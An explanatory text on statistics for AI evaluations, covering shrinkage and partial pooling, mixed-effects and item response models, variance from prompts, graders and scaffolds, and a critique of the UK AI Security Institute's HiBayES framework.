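James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so the estimates for some groups can get worse. In the simple normal case, by the formulas above, shrinkage increases a group's expected squared error when d² is greater than 2τ² + V. Such a group's true value lies more than about 1.4 between-group standard deviations from the shared mean. If the true values follow a normal distribution, this affects up to 16% of groups.

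According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for one of k means by as much as about k/4. For their 18 players, the worst case was a factor of 4.6. They included Clemente, a player known to be exceptional, as an unfavourable test. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate of .290 was slightly further off than the original .400.

If an AI model always passes or always fails a pass-or-fail task, its observed success rate is exactly right however few runs there are, and any shrinkage makes the estimate worse. An evaluator cannot tell from five passes whether the true rate is 100% or 80%, but strong pooling is a poor choice for a benchmark with many tasks at the extremes.

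This limitation matters most when an evaluator cares about one particular group. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) notes that James–Stein results generally do not guarantee a better estimate of any particular quantity. An evaluator who will act on one task's score therefore needs a better reason to pool than a lower total error across all tasks.

### Pooling topics within AI benchmarks

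Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used empirical Bayes to estimate an AI model's accuracy on individual topics within a benchmark. Each topic is a group, and many have only a few questions. They tested four small language models on a dozen multiple-choice datasets and some text-generation tasks, with 40 to more than 200 groups per dataset.

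A regression first predicted the accuracy on each topic from features such as which AI model was answering, its confidence and the subject of the questions. The final estimate was a weighted average of this prediction and the topic's own score, so each topic was shrunk toward its own prediction rather than a shared mean. The between-group variance was estimated as the average squared gap between scores and predictions minus the average sampling variance, or zero if the result was negative. When the regression predicts poorly, the gaps are large and the topic's own score gets more weight.

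To measure the errors, they drew small samples from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset. On the multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error was on average 30% lower than with simple averages and 20% lower than with the regression alone. With ten questions per topic, the median reduction compared with simple averages was 19%. With 50 questions per topic, it was 14%, because the simple averages were already more accurate.

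The method did not always beat simple averages. On the text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, its mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for simple averages. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, it more than halved the error. Overall, the results are good evidence for pooling when a benchmark has dozens of small topics, but much weaker evidence for pooling five agent tasks, because five groups provide little information about the shared distribution.

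Fogliato and colleagues also warn against using the method when only some of the groups matter, because it is designed to keep the average error low across all of them. Their confidence intervals were 20% narrower on average than ordinary ones, and coverage was usually above 90%, but the theory only guarantees coverage averaged over the topics. An interval for one unusual topic could miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

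Researchers have since used the same ideas elsewhere in AI. Reward models predict human ratings of AI output, and *PEBS* (2026) uses the shrinkage weight to calibrate them separately for each rater. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) uses a rule inspired by James and Stein to estimate average rewards during language model training. Both show that the method is useful outside benchmarking, but neither tests whether it improves estimates of benchmark scores.

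In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), shrinking each AI forecast toward the mean for its cluster of related questions did not meaningfully improve the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Allowing for unequal variances or working on the logit scale did not help either. One possible reason is that related questions can have very different answers. For example, a company may be far less likely to release a product this month than at some point this year. Related subject matter alone is therefore a weak reason for pooling, including for tasks in an AI evaluation.

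### Exchangeability

The shrinkage formula treats all groups alike, on the assumption that they are exchangeable. Lecture slides from UC Irvine (2019) define exchangeability to mean that shuffling the groups' labels does not change the joint probability distribution of their true values. In an AI evaluation, this means that before seeing any results, the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes one task from another. The tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, as long as the evaluator could not have said in advance which ones would be hard.

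Exchangeability thus depends on what the analyst knows. Teaching notes from the University of Helsinki quote a standard textbook's remark that "ignorance implies exchangeability" and give the example of measurements from different farms. If we know only that the measurements come from several farms, they are exchangeable, but they may not be once we learn which farm each came from. Similarly, an evaluator who wrote the tasks and knows what skills they need usually has information that distinguishes them, so the tasks may not be exchangeable.

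Many statisticians are uneasy about this assumption, according to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022). In the blog post *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* (2006), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a student's examination where a fellow examiner doubted that the 50 US states were exchangeable. Gelman answered that no pooling and complete pooling also treat the states as exchangeable, because they are special cases of the same model, with infinite and zero variance between groups respectively.

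The reply is mathematically correct and answers anyone who prefers complete pooling well, but it is a less convincing argument against no pooling. A mistake about whether the tasks are alike changes the partially pooled estimate for task A but not the unpooled one, which doesn't depend on the results from tasks B to E.

### A dangerous skill among ordinary tasks

Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks with five runs each, and only one task needs a dangerous skill, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. The AI model passes that task in all five runs. It does badly on the other 19 tasks, never passing six of them and passing eight once, four twice and one three times.

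The overall success rate is 24%, and the method of moments gives a c of about 4.8, so the strength of pooling this time comes from the data rather than from an unusual prior. The estimate for the dangerous task is (5 + 4.8 × 0.24)/(5 + 4.8), or 63%. If the company had set a limit of 80% for this skill, the simple average would exceed it but the pooled estimate would not.

Whether the 63% estimate is reasonable depends on why the evaluator singled out the task. If only its score set it apart, some shrinkage is right, because the highest of 20 noisy scores is probably partly luck. But the evaluator knew beforehand that this task needed a different skill, so the tasks were not exchangeable, and failures on the other 19 are weak evidence about this one.

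One remedy is to add what the evaluator knows to the statistical model. *Choosing a hierarchical prior*, from the university data analysis course BE/BI 103 b, discusses experiments run on two instruments. If the instrument may affect the measurements, the analyst has to model that difference explicitly. An evaluator can similarly include a feature for whether a task needs the dangerous skill. Groups that do not seem exchangeable may become so once the model accounts for such features, and each estimate then moves toward the mean of similar tasks. Bernardo's *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (1996) describes a more general version called partial exchangeability, which leads to hierarchical models for related but different experiments.

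The drawback is that only task A has this feature, so the feature's effect has to be estimated from the same five runs, and pooling no longer helps. With a flat prior, the result is the same as for task A on its own, an estimate of 86% with a very wide credible interval. That interval reflects the evidence from the five runs more accurately, but it does not establish whether the AI model is above the limit. Pooling would help again if several tasks needed the skill.

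Choosing features after seeing the results is also risky. Almost any task has something unusual about it, so an analyst could find a reason to exempt whichever score they wanted to keep. Evaluators can avoid this by writing down before the test which tasks they will treat as a separate kind.

The other remedy is to make extreme groups move less, either by using a shared distribution with heavier tails, which allows for more groups far from the mean, or by limiting the movement directly. Efron and Morris took the second approach and capped how far any estimate could move from the player's own average. One version kept 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinkage and lowered the worst-case error for a single player from 4.6 times to 1.5 times that of the player's own average. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, close to the actual .346.

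But the cap made the estimate for Thurman Munson worse. Munson started the season at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of it. Full shrinkage gave an estimate of .244, while the capped version gave .218. No one could tell from the 45 at-bats alone that Clemente's start largely reflected ability while Munson's was mostly bad luck. Efron and Morris could expect the cap to help Clemente because they knew how he had hit in earlier years.

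*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes versions of both remedies for repeated AI forecasts of the same question. Where possible, it shrinks the forecasts toward a centre specific to that question, such as the forecast of a human crowd. The researchers also tried setting a minimum weight on the AI model's own forecasts, which limits how far disagreement between runs can move the result. In an AI evaluation, an earlier test of the same skill could provide a comparable centre.

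When a decision depends on a single task, running that task more times is often a better use of effort than refining the shared distribution. If the AI model passed the dangerous task another 15 times in a row, and the shared mean and strength of pooling stayed the same, its pooled estimate would rise from 63% to 85%. If it began to fail, the evaluator would learn that the first five passes had been lucky.

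## Statistical models for pass-or-fail results

The pooled estimates so far came from one AI model on one set of tasks. Many evaluations compare several AI models, and some also vary the prompt, the scaffold or the grader. An analyst needs equations with a term for each of these factors to separate their effects.

### One success rate for every run

The simplest statistical model has one unknown, the success probability p. The number of passes k in n runs then follows a binomial distribution, written

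k ~ Binomial(n, p).

This model assumes that every run has the same chance of passing and that no run affects another. For the invented table, it estimates the pass rate as the simple average, 40%, with the usual standard error.

Too many tasks with unanimous results would be evidence against the binomial model. If p is 0.4, the chance that all five runs of a task agree is 0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵, or about 9%. Three of the five invented tasks have unanimous results, which would happen in only about 0.6% of evaluations under this model. The number of passes per task should have a variance of 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2, but the observed variance is 5.5. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion. Harrison (2015) reports in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* that researchers often fail to model it and so get biased estimates and standard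 errors.

An analyst who has only one AI model and one run per task cannot make this check, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of data as tasks of equal difficulty.

### An effect for each AI model and each task

A logistic mixed-effects model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. If AI model i attempts task j, the equations are

logit(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ − dⱼ, with dⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²).

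The abilities aᵢ are fixed effects. The difficulties dⱼ are random effects with a standard deviation of σ, so a task that every AI model fails gets a high but finite difficulty. Their mean is set to zero because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The inverse logit, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a logit x back into a probability. Here are the results for two AI models whose abilities differ by 1:

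| Task difficulty | Success rate, ability 1 | Success rate, ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 98% | 99% |
| 0 (typical) | 73% | 88% |
| 5 (very hard) | 2% | 5% |

The more able AI model has 2.7 times the odds of passing in every row, but its probability of passing is 15 percentage points higher on the typical task and about 1 point higher on the easy one.

A statistical model that only adds ability and difficulty gives the abler AI model a better chance of passing every task. It can't represent two AI models with opposite strengths, such as one that reliably passes task A and fails task B and another that does the reverse. The analyst can allow for such cases by adding an interaction, an extra random effect for each pairing of AI model and task.

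For agents, the interaction between AI models and tasks is substantial. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* fits a logistic mixed-effects model to 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks. On the logit scale, the standard deviation was 2.41 for task difficulty within a benchmark, 0.78 for the AI models' overall abilities, and 0.88 for the interaction. An AI model's particular strengths and weaknesses therefore mattered about as much as its general ability.

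The equations also assume that task difficulties follow a bell curve. Two separate clusters, such as trivial tasks and nearly impossible ones, would be evidence against that.

### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to estimate each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, uses the equation above.

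CAISI (2026) used the one-parameter version to evaluate the Chinese AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro, combining 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models on one ability scale. It cited the version's simplicity and strong predictive performance. It gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a benchmark with many questions would not dominate. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI fitted one such statistical model for overall capability and another for cyber capability.

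The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* attributes the Rasch model's special status partly to the sufficiency of sum scores. This means that once we know how many tasks an AI model passed, which ones it passed adds nothing to the estimate of its ability. If all the AI models attempt the same tasks equally often, ranking them by estimated ability therefore gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate.

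The Rasch model is more useful when AI models have attempted different tasks. It gives a higher ability estimate for passing half of a hard set than for passing half of an easy set, provided that other AI models have attempted tasks from both sets. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a cyber benchmark at 32% from its results on a subset of the tasks.

The two-parameter version multiplies aᵢ − dⱼ by each task's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to the answers of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

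The extra parameter is hard to estimate, though. If an item happens to separate the tested AI models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The researchers divided the AI models into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items, and re-estimated those items' discrimination using the other half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68%.

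Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. Some standard tools became infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluation of five AI models therefore has little chance of estimating each task's discrimination. The one-parameter version is usually the better choice, even though it assumes that all tasks discriminate equally, which is probably false.

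Both versions also assume a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one common factor explained only 47% of the variation in the AI models' scores across the eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. AI models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and a single "safety" score would hide that trade-off.

### Typical-task success and average success

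Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1 and the task difficulties have a standard deviation of 3. On a task of average difficulty, its success rate is the inverse logit of 1, or 73%. But its average success rate across all the tasks is only about 61%.

The difference arises because the inverse logit is nonlinear. The success rate is 73% on a task of average difficulty, 98% on a task 3 logits easier (a gain of 25 points), and 12% on a task 3 logits harder (a loss of 61 points). Differences in difficulty that cancel on the logit scale therefore don't cancel on the probability scale, and the average success rate moves toward 50%.

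The analyst can get the average by simulating many difficulties, converting each logit to a probability and taking the mean. A common shortcut is to divide the mean logit by √(1 + 0.346σ²) before converting it, which gives 62% here.

*A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* distinguishes conditional effects, which apply at a given value of the random effect, from marginal effects, which do not depend on it. Here, the 73% is conditional on a typical task and the 61% is marginal. The simple average estimates the marginal figure, so a reader who compares it with the conditional figure could mistake a difference in definition for a change in performance.

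The gap can be larger with real agent data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates an overall mean logit of −1.95, which corresponds to a 12% success rate for a typical AI model and scaffold on a typical task from a typical benchmark. Averaging over all the random effects in the published estimates gives a success rate of about 33%.

The choice of figure can reverse a ranking if AI models differ in how much their success varies between tasks. Suppose a second AI model has a mean logit of 0.8 and a standard deviation of only 1. It passes a typical task 69% of the time, below the first AI model's 73%, but its average success rate is 66%, above the first AI model's 61%. A report should state which figure it gives. The average is usually the better main figure because it predicts the share of tasks that an AI model will pass.

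*Creation of Interpretable Summary Measures in Displaying Results from Mixed-effects Logit Models* explains that coefficients from these regressions apply only to cases with the same random effect. Here, that means a coefficient for the difference between two AI models compares their odds of passing the same task. Raising a model's ability from 1 to 2 multiplies its odds of passing any given task by 2.7. Its average success rate across tasks rises from 61% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

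On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, they scored 79% and 46%, an odds ratio of 4.4. A spread in task difficulty of about 2.5 logits would be enough to explain the difference between the two odds ratios.

The scores on SWE-Bench Verified were much closer, at 81% and 74%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. Task difficulties would have to vary implausibly widely to reconcile that ratio with the 14-fold figure. Either the difficulties on SWE-Bench Verified are far from a bell curve, perhaps because some tasks are nearly impossible for both models, or GPT-5.5's advantage depends on the kind of task.

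### Success rates that spread toward 0 and 1

A beta-binomial model gives each task its own success rate directly, without going through a difficulty:

kⱼ ~ Binomial(n, qⱼ), with qⱼ ~ Beta(cm, c(1 − m)).

Here kⱼ is the number of passes on task j and qⱼ is the task's success rate. The mean m and the number c are the same as in the pooling formula. All tasks have success rates close to m when c is large, and most have rates near 0 or 1 when c is small. With a mean of 40%, the distribution of success rates becomes U-shaped once c falls below about 1.7.

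One estimate of c from the invented table is 0.39. At that value, the beta-binomial model predicts five identical results on 72% of tasks, compared with 9% for the binomial model. The actual share is 60%. Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model for GAIA, an agent benchmark where AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks.

A single success rate cannot explain such results, but a logistic mixed-effects model can. With a mean logit of 1 and a task standard deviation of 3, 55% of tasks would have five identical results. The logistic model fails to explain such results only if it has no task effect or its prior keeps the spread of task difficulties too narrow. Harrison used simulations to compare the beta-binomial model with a similar remedy that gives each data point its own random effect on the logit scale.

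One advantage of the beta-binomial model is that m is already an average success rate. If a regression for logit(m) has no further random effects, an analyst can convert its result directly to an average success rate.

A single beta distribution cannot produce clusters of tasks at 0%, 50% and 100% all at once, so it is the wrong model for results with that pattern. Drawing a separate success rate for every pairing of AI model and task is also wrong if the same tasks tend to be hard for different AI models. This is usually true to some extent, so a comparison of several AI models also needs a shared task effect. If the results vary no more than the binomial model predicts, the estimate of c will be very large and the simpler equation is enough.

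### What NIST learned about the questions

A fitted mixed-effects model also provides information about the tasks. Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to the answers of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. According to NIST's summary, the chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than the physics and biology questions.

The people who wrote the questions had also labelled their difficulty, but these labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert-level all had a median difficulty close to the overall average. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. An evaluator who grouped questions by these labels for pooling would have gained little.

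Difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions. If strong AI models all fail a question that looks easy, its answer key may be wrong. A question that is really hard can get the same estimate, so someone still has to read the question.

NIST also split the variance in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency across attempts at the same question. It compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests: "Penguins in a Table", which has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether arguments are valid. The AI models averaged about 83% on both. They were more consistent across attempts at the same penguin question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions than between fallacy questions.

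These two differences are linked because the total variance of pass-or-fail results with an average of 83% is always 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so more variance between questions means less within them. But the split affects how an evaluator should spend a budget. Suppose the variance between questions were 0.10 on the penguin task and 0.04 on the fallacy task, with the rest within questions. With 50 questions run once each, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 5.3 points on both tasks. Running each question ten times would reduce it to 4.6 points on the penguin task and 3.2 points on the fallacy task.

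### Which effects should be random

The choice between fixed and random effects depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to generalize about. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions as random effects and AI models as fixed effects, as is usual. Prompt wordings are also random, because the results should apply to other wordings someone might have used. Temperature is fixed, like the dose of a drug. Interactions between a fixed and a random factor, such as AI model and question, are random.

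Treating AI models as random effects makes sense for some purposes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does so because it measures how well benchmarks distinguish AI models in general. However, this treatment shrinks each AI model's estimate toward the others, which is undesirable when an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is unusually dangerous.

Whether to treat scaffold effects as random depends on the claim. A company that will deploy one agent can treat that agent's scaffold as part of the system under test. A claim about the AI model itself should hold for other reasonable scaffolds, so their effects should be random. Messing also treats them as random, counting each scaffold as a prompt variant because it sets the agent's system prompt and tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that scaffolds affect some tasks more than others. Its task-by-scaffold interaction had a standard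 deviation of 1.03, so changing the scaffold often changed which tasks an agent solved.

Random effects also require exchangeability. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four prompt wordings gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ended before giving an answer. Including this wording and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. Messing excluded it because it changed the required answer format and so was not a random draw from the same population as the others.

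Graders are harder to classify. Messing treats AI graders as fixed because people choose them deliberately, but widens the interval to reflect their disagreement and account for other graders that could have been chosen. The interval is then too wide if the evaluator only wants the verdict of one fixed panel. In simulations of that case, 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

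Messing used three AI graders on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Most responses were clearly safe, so the graders disagreed mainly about a small number of borderline cases. In the MMLU analysis, which had no AI grader, differences between questions were the largest source of variance. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the factors that mattered on another benchmark will matter on their own, and needs to run a small pilot that varies several factors.

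### Leaving out a source of variation

If the equations omit a factor that varies in the data, its effects end up in the remaining noise. The analyst then treats results that share a prompt or a grader as independent, and the error bar is usually too narrow. In a logistic regression, the omission also changes the estimates. In the earlier example, the two AI models' abilities differed by 1 logit when the equations included task difficulty. Without it, the estimated difference would be about 0.47 logits, the gap between the logits of their average success rates.

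A factor that never varies is worse, because the data cannot show its effect. Suppose an evaluator uses one grader, and switching graders would shift the score with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the AI model passes half of 100 independent tasks, the textbook standard error is 5 points and the correct one is 5.4, so a nominal 95% interval has 93% coverage. With 2,000 tasks, the standard errors are 1.1 and 2.3 points, and coverage falls to 66% because the extra tasks narrow the interval but leave it centred on one grader's scoring.

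Messing found this pattern using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Three AI graders judged each match under five prompt wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. Intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but their coverage was 78% with 2,000 matches. Intervals that accounted for differences between graders and prompts stayed at or above 95%.

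Scaffolds had a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 AI models under six scaffolds. The interaction between AI models and scaffolds had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The published intervals, which include only run-to-run noise, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. Intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffolds overlapped for every pair.

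Varying a factor costs money, but a partial design can provide most of the benefit. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

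## HiBayES: the UK AI Security Institute's framework

HiBayES combines partial pooling, regressions for pass-or-fail results and Bayesian credible intervals in one procedure, and includes software to run it. Luettgau and colleagues published the paper in May 2025 and revised it that July. They criticize the habit of ranking AI models by average score alone, and that of averaging results before running a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large compared with its standard error. Averaging first hides how much the results vary between runs and tasks.

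### From evaluation logs to a statistical model

HiBayES reads logs from Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations. AISI's *The HiBayES Workflow* divides the analysis into loading, processing, modelling, checking and communication, and a single settings file controls all five stages. Loading turns the logs into a table with one row per evaluation sample and columns for details such as the AI model, task and score. Processing filters the rows and prepares the columns for analysis, and leaves the original table unchanged.

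The example settings drop any row that lacks an AI model, task or score, which can affect the result. Dropping the row is harmless if a faulty log caused the missing value. But if an AI model passes six of ten runs, fails two and crashes in the other two without getting a score, dropping the crashes raises its success rate from 60% to 75%. The evaluator should therefore decide before the test whether a crash counts as a failure.

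At the modelling stage, the analyst picks a ready-made statistical model or writes a new one. AISI's *Statistical Models* lists binomial models with two or three levels, such as an overall mean, groups and subgroups. It also lists a non-hierarchical binomial regression and an ordered logistic model for graded scores. AISI's *Skewed Score Analysis* uses the ordered logistic model to compare a human grader with an AI grader on a scale from 0 to 10.

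An analysis can therefore use HiBayES without any partial pooling. The sample settings in AISI's *Getting Started* fit the non-hierarchical regression, which treats AI models and capabilities as fixed effects. A report that mentions only "HiBayES" leaves out the analyst's choice of statistical model, which is the most important detail.

The list has no beta-binomial model, although Luettgau and colleagues recommend one for agent evaluations. An analyst who wants one has to write it in NumPyro, the library HiBayES uses to fit its models. AISI also warns that the package is still in development and that users should expect bugs.

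The main advantage of HiBayES over a one-off script is that others can repeat the analysis. It saves the processed data, the fitted statistical models and the results of the checks together. It also works with DVC, a version-control tool for data, which reruns only the stages whose inputs or settings have changed. AISI intends the software for people who have already explored their data and have candidate statistical models in mind.

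### Checks before and after fitting

Before fitting the model, the analyst can run a prior predictive check, which simulates results from the priors alone. If the simulated results look absurd, the priors need changing.

The check is useful because priors on the logit scale can be misleading. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 looks vague, but it puts about three quarters of its probability on success rates below 5% or above 95%. The prior for the overall mean in the paper's examples has a standard deviation of 1 and puts 95% of its probability on rates between 12% and 88%. This prior is reasonable for many benchmarks but a poor fit for a test that nearly every AI model fails.

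Most hierarchical models have no simple formula for the posterior, so HiBayES uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method draws parameter values in sequence, visiting each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability. The mean of the draws estimates the posterior mean, and the narrowest range containing 95% of them estimates the HPDI. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws to tune the sampler and 2,000 to 4,000 draws that they keep.

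Running several chains lets analysts check whether the chains agree. The R-hat statistic compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within each one. It is close to 1 when the chains have explored the same region and larger when they have settled in different places. AISI's *Checkers* sets the default limit at 1.01.

Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be equally informative. Luettgau and colleagues ask for an effective sample size of at least 4,000, while the software's default minimum is 1,000. With 1,000 effective draws, the simulation error in a posterior mean is only about 3% of the posterior's standard deviation. Taking more draws, even 16,000, adds no evidence about the AI model, so it can't make up for an evaluation having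 only five tasks.

The software also counts divergences, which occur when the sampler's numerical steps break down. They often happen when the spread between groups is close to zero, because the group effects are squeezed into a narrow range. Rewriting each effect as the mean plus the spread times a standard normal variable often solves the problem. The default setting allows no divergences, but AISI's example files allow 5 or 10. An analyst who uses a looser limit should report it, since the sampler may have missed part of the posterior.

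A wrong statistical model can pass all of these checks. For the five invented tasks, a sampler would easily estimate one success rate for all 25 runs. A posterior predictive check, which simulates new results from the fitted model, could reveal the mistake because far too few simulated tasks would have five identical results. The paper mentions this check but does not demonstrate it, though the current software includes a plot for it.

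### Comparing statistical models with WAIC

Luettgau and colleagues recommend fitting several statistical models of increasing complexity and drawing conclusions from the one that fits best. They compare them using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each would predict new data. On the scale they use,

WAIC = Σ log(mean likelihood of result i) − Σ variance of the log-likelihood of result i,

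where the mean and variance are taken over the posterior draws. The first sum measures how well the statistical model fits the observed results. The second is a penalty for flexibility, and it roughly equals the number of parameters in simple cases. Higher scores, which are usually the ones closer to zero, are better. Some other programs multiply the score by −2, so that lower is better.

The invented table gives a rough illustration. With a success rate of 40%, the binomial model has a log-likelihood of −13.6 for the five task totals. A beta-binomial model with the same mean and a c of 0.39 has a log-likelihood of −8.0, so the data are about 280 times more probable under it. Its extra parameter increases its penalty by about 1 point, but it still scores about 4.6 points better.

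However, five tasks are too few for a reliable comparison. Task A alone accounts for 3.3 points of the difference in fit, while tasks B and C favour the binomial. The standard error of the total difference, calculated from the variation between tasks, is 3.8 points. A WAIC comparison can therefore be inconclusive in the kind of small evaluation where the choice of statistical model matters most.

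The WAIC score also depends on what counts as new data. If the statistical model includes an effect for each task and the likelihood uses those effects, WAIC estimates how well the model would predict more results on the same tasks. A good score is then weak evidence of how well it would predict results on other tasks. Measuring that requires a score computed by leaving out whole tasks, although Luettgau and colleagues present the comparison of statistical models as a way to generalize beyond the tested items.

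HiBayES now reports WAIC for information only, without a pass or fail. It also offers leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well the model can predict each result from all the others. The software approximates this without refitting the model each time, and the check fails if removing any single result would change the posterior too much for the approximation to be reliable. This is safer than WAIC alone, but if each run of a task is a separate data point, leaving one run out still keeps the task's other runs in the data.

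Another problem with choosing the best-fitting statistical model is that the final credible interval is calculated as if that model were correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about the choice. Evaluators can show how much this matters by also reporting the main result from the second-best-fitting model.

### One AI model on coding and reasoning

The paper's first use case estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed in two domains. It attempted 1,257 coding items from the benchmarks MBPP and DS-1000, and 6,768 reasoning items from BoolQ and RACE-H. Luettgau and colleagues used one run per item and added up the correct answers in each domain. In simplified form, their equations are

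kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), with logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

where kⱼ is the number of correct answers among the nⱼ items in domain j. The estimated success rate was 47% for coding, with a 95% HPDI from 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an HPDI from 83% to 85%.

They argue that the simple average overstates overall performance because reasoning has over five times as many items. Counting every item equally gives

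(1,257 × 47% + 6,768 × 84%)/8,025 ≈ 78%,

while counting the domains equally gives (47% + 84%)/2 = 65.5%. If a company had set a threshold of 70%, the choice of weights would decide whether the AI model exceeded it.

HiBayES places its overall estimate midway between the two domains, which an analyst can also do by averaging the two domain scores. The correction of more than 12 points therefore comes from weighting the two domains equally rather than from partial pooling. The simple average of 47% and 84% is 65.5%, whereas HiBayES averages on the logit scale, where the midpoint corresponds to 68%. This small difference comes from the choice of scale.

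A hierarchical model cannot determine how much each domain should matter, so the evaluator has to choose the weights. Equal weights suit an evaluator who considers coding and reasoning equally important, but for a product that will spend 80% of its time on coding, the relevant average is about 54%. Weighting can also be a problem within a domain. DS-1000's 1,000 problems make up about four fifths of the coding items, and this use case does not separate them from MBPP's.

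Luettgau and colleagues also report that the ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the HPDIs and warn that using them could cause overconfidence. But they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which normally extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Textbook 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported success rates and item counts, are almost the same as the HPDIs, running from 44% to 50% for coding and from 83% to 85% for reasoning. With more than a thousand items in each domain, partial pooling has very little effect.

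The standard error for overall performance is simple to calculate for these two equally weighted domains, although Luettgau and colleagues say that averaging by domain first would not give a reliable one. The domains' standard errors are 1.4 and 0.45 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is √(1.4² + 0.45²)/2, or about 0.7 points.

The HiBayES interval for the overall mean is far wider and spans the results of both domains. The model treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a larger population of domains, and the interval is for that population's mean. The standard error of that mean, calculated from the two domain scores, would be 18.5 points, but two domains are too few to make even that figure trustworthy. The wide interval is a reason to be cautious about general claims, but its width depends heavily on the priors.

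The t-test is also a weak baseline in this use case. Luettgau and colleagues chose a paired test because the same AI model attempted both domains. A paired test needs two lists of equal length, so they would have to discard reasoning items or pad the coding list. But the items don't need to be paired, because no coding item corresponds to a particular reasoning item. An unpaired comparison works with lists of any length and gives a difference of 37 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Like HiBayES, it shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on reasoning.

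### Two AI models on four benchmarks

The second use case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the same four benchmarks. The statistical model now has effects for AI models, domains and the benchmarks within each domain. According to AISI's announcement, Luettgau and colleagues found similar differences with HiBayES and with t-tests. They see the advantage of HiBayES as showing the size and uncertainty of all the differences at once.

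HiBayES is convenient, particularly when an evaluator adds a third AI model, because the analyst only has to extend the list of AI models. A t-test compares only two averages, so three AI models need several t-tests or another method. Other regressions, including ones without random effects or priors, make this equally easy, so the convenience is an argument for regression in general more than for a hierarchical model.

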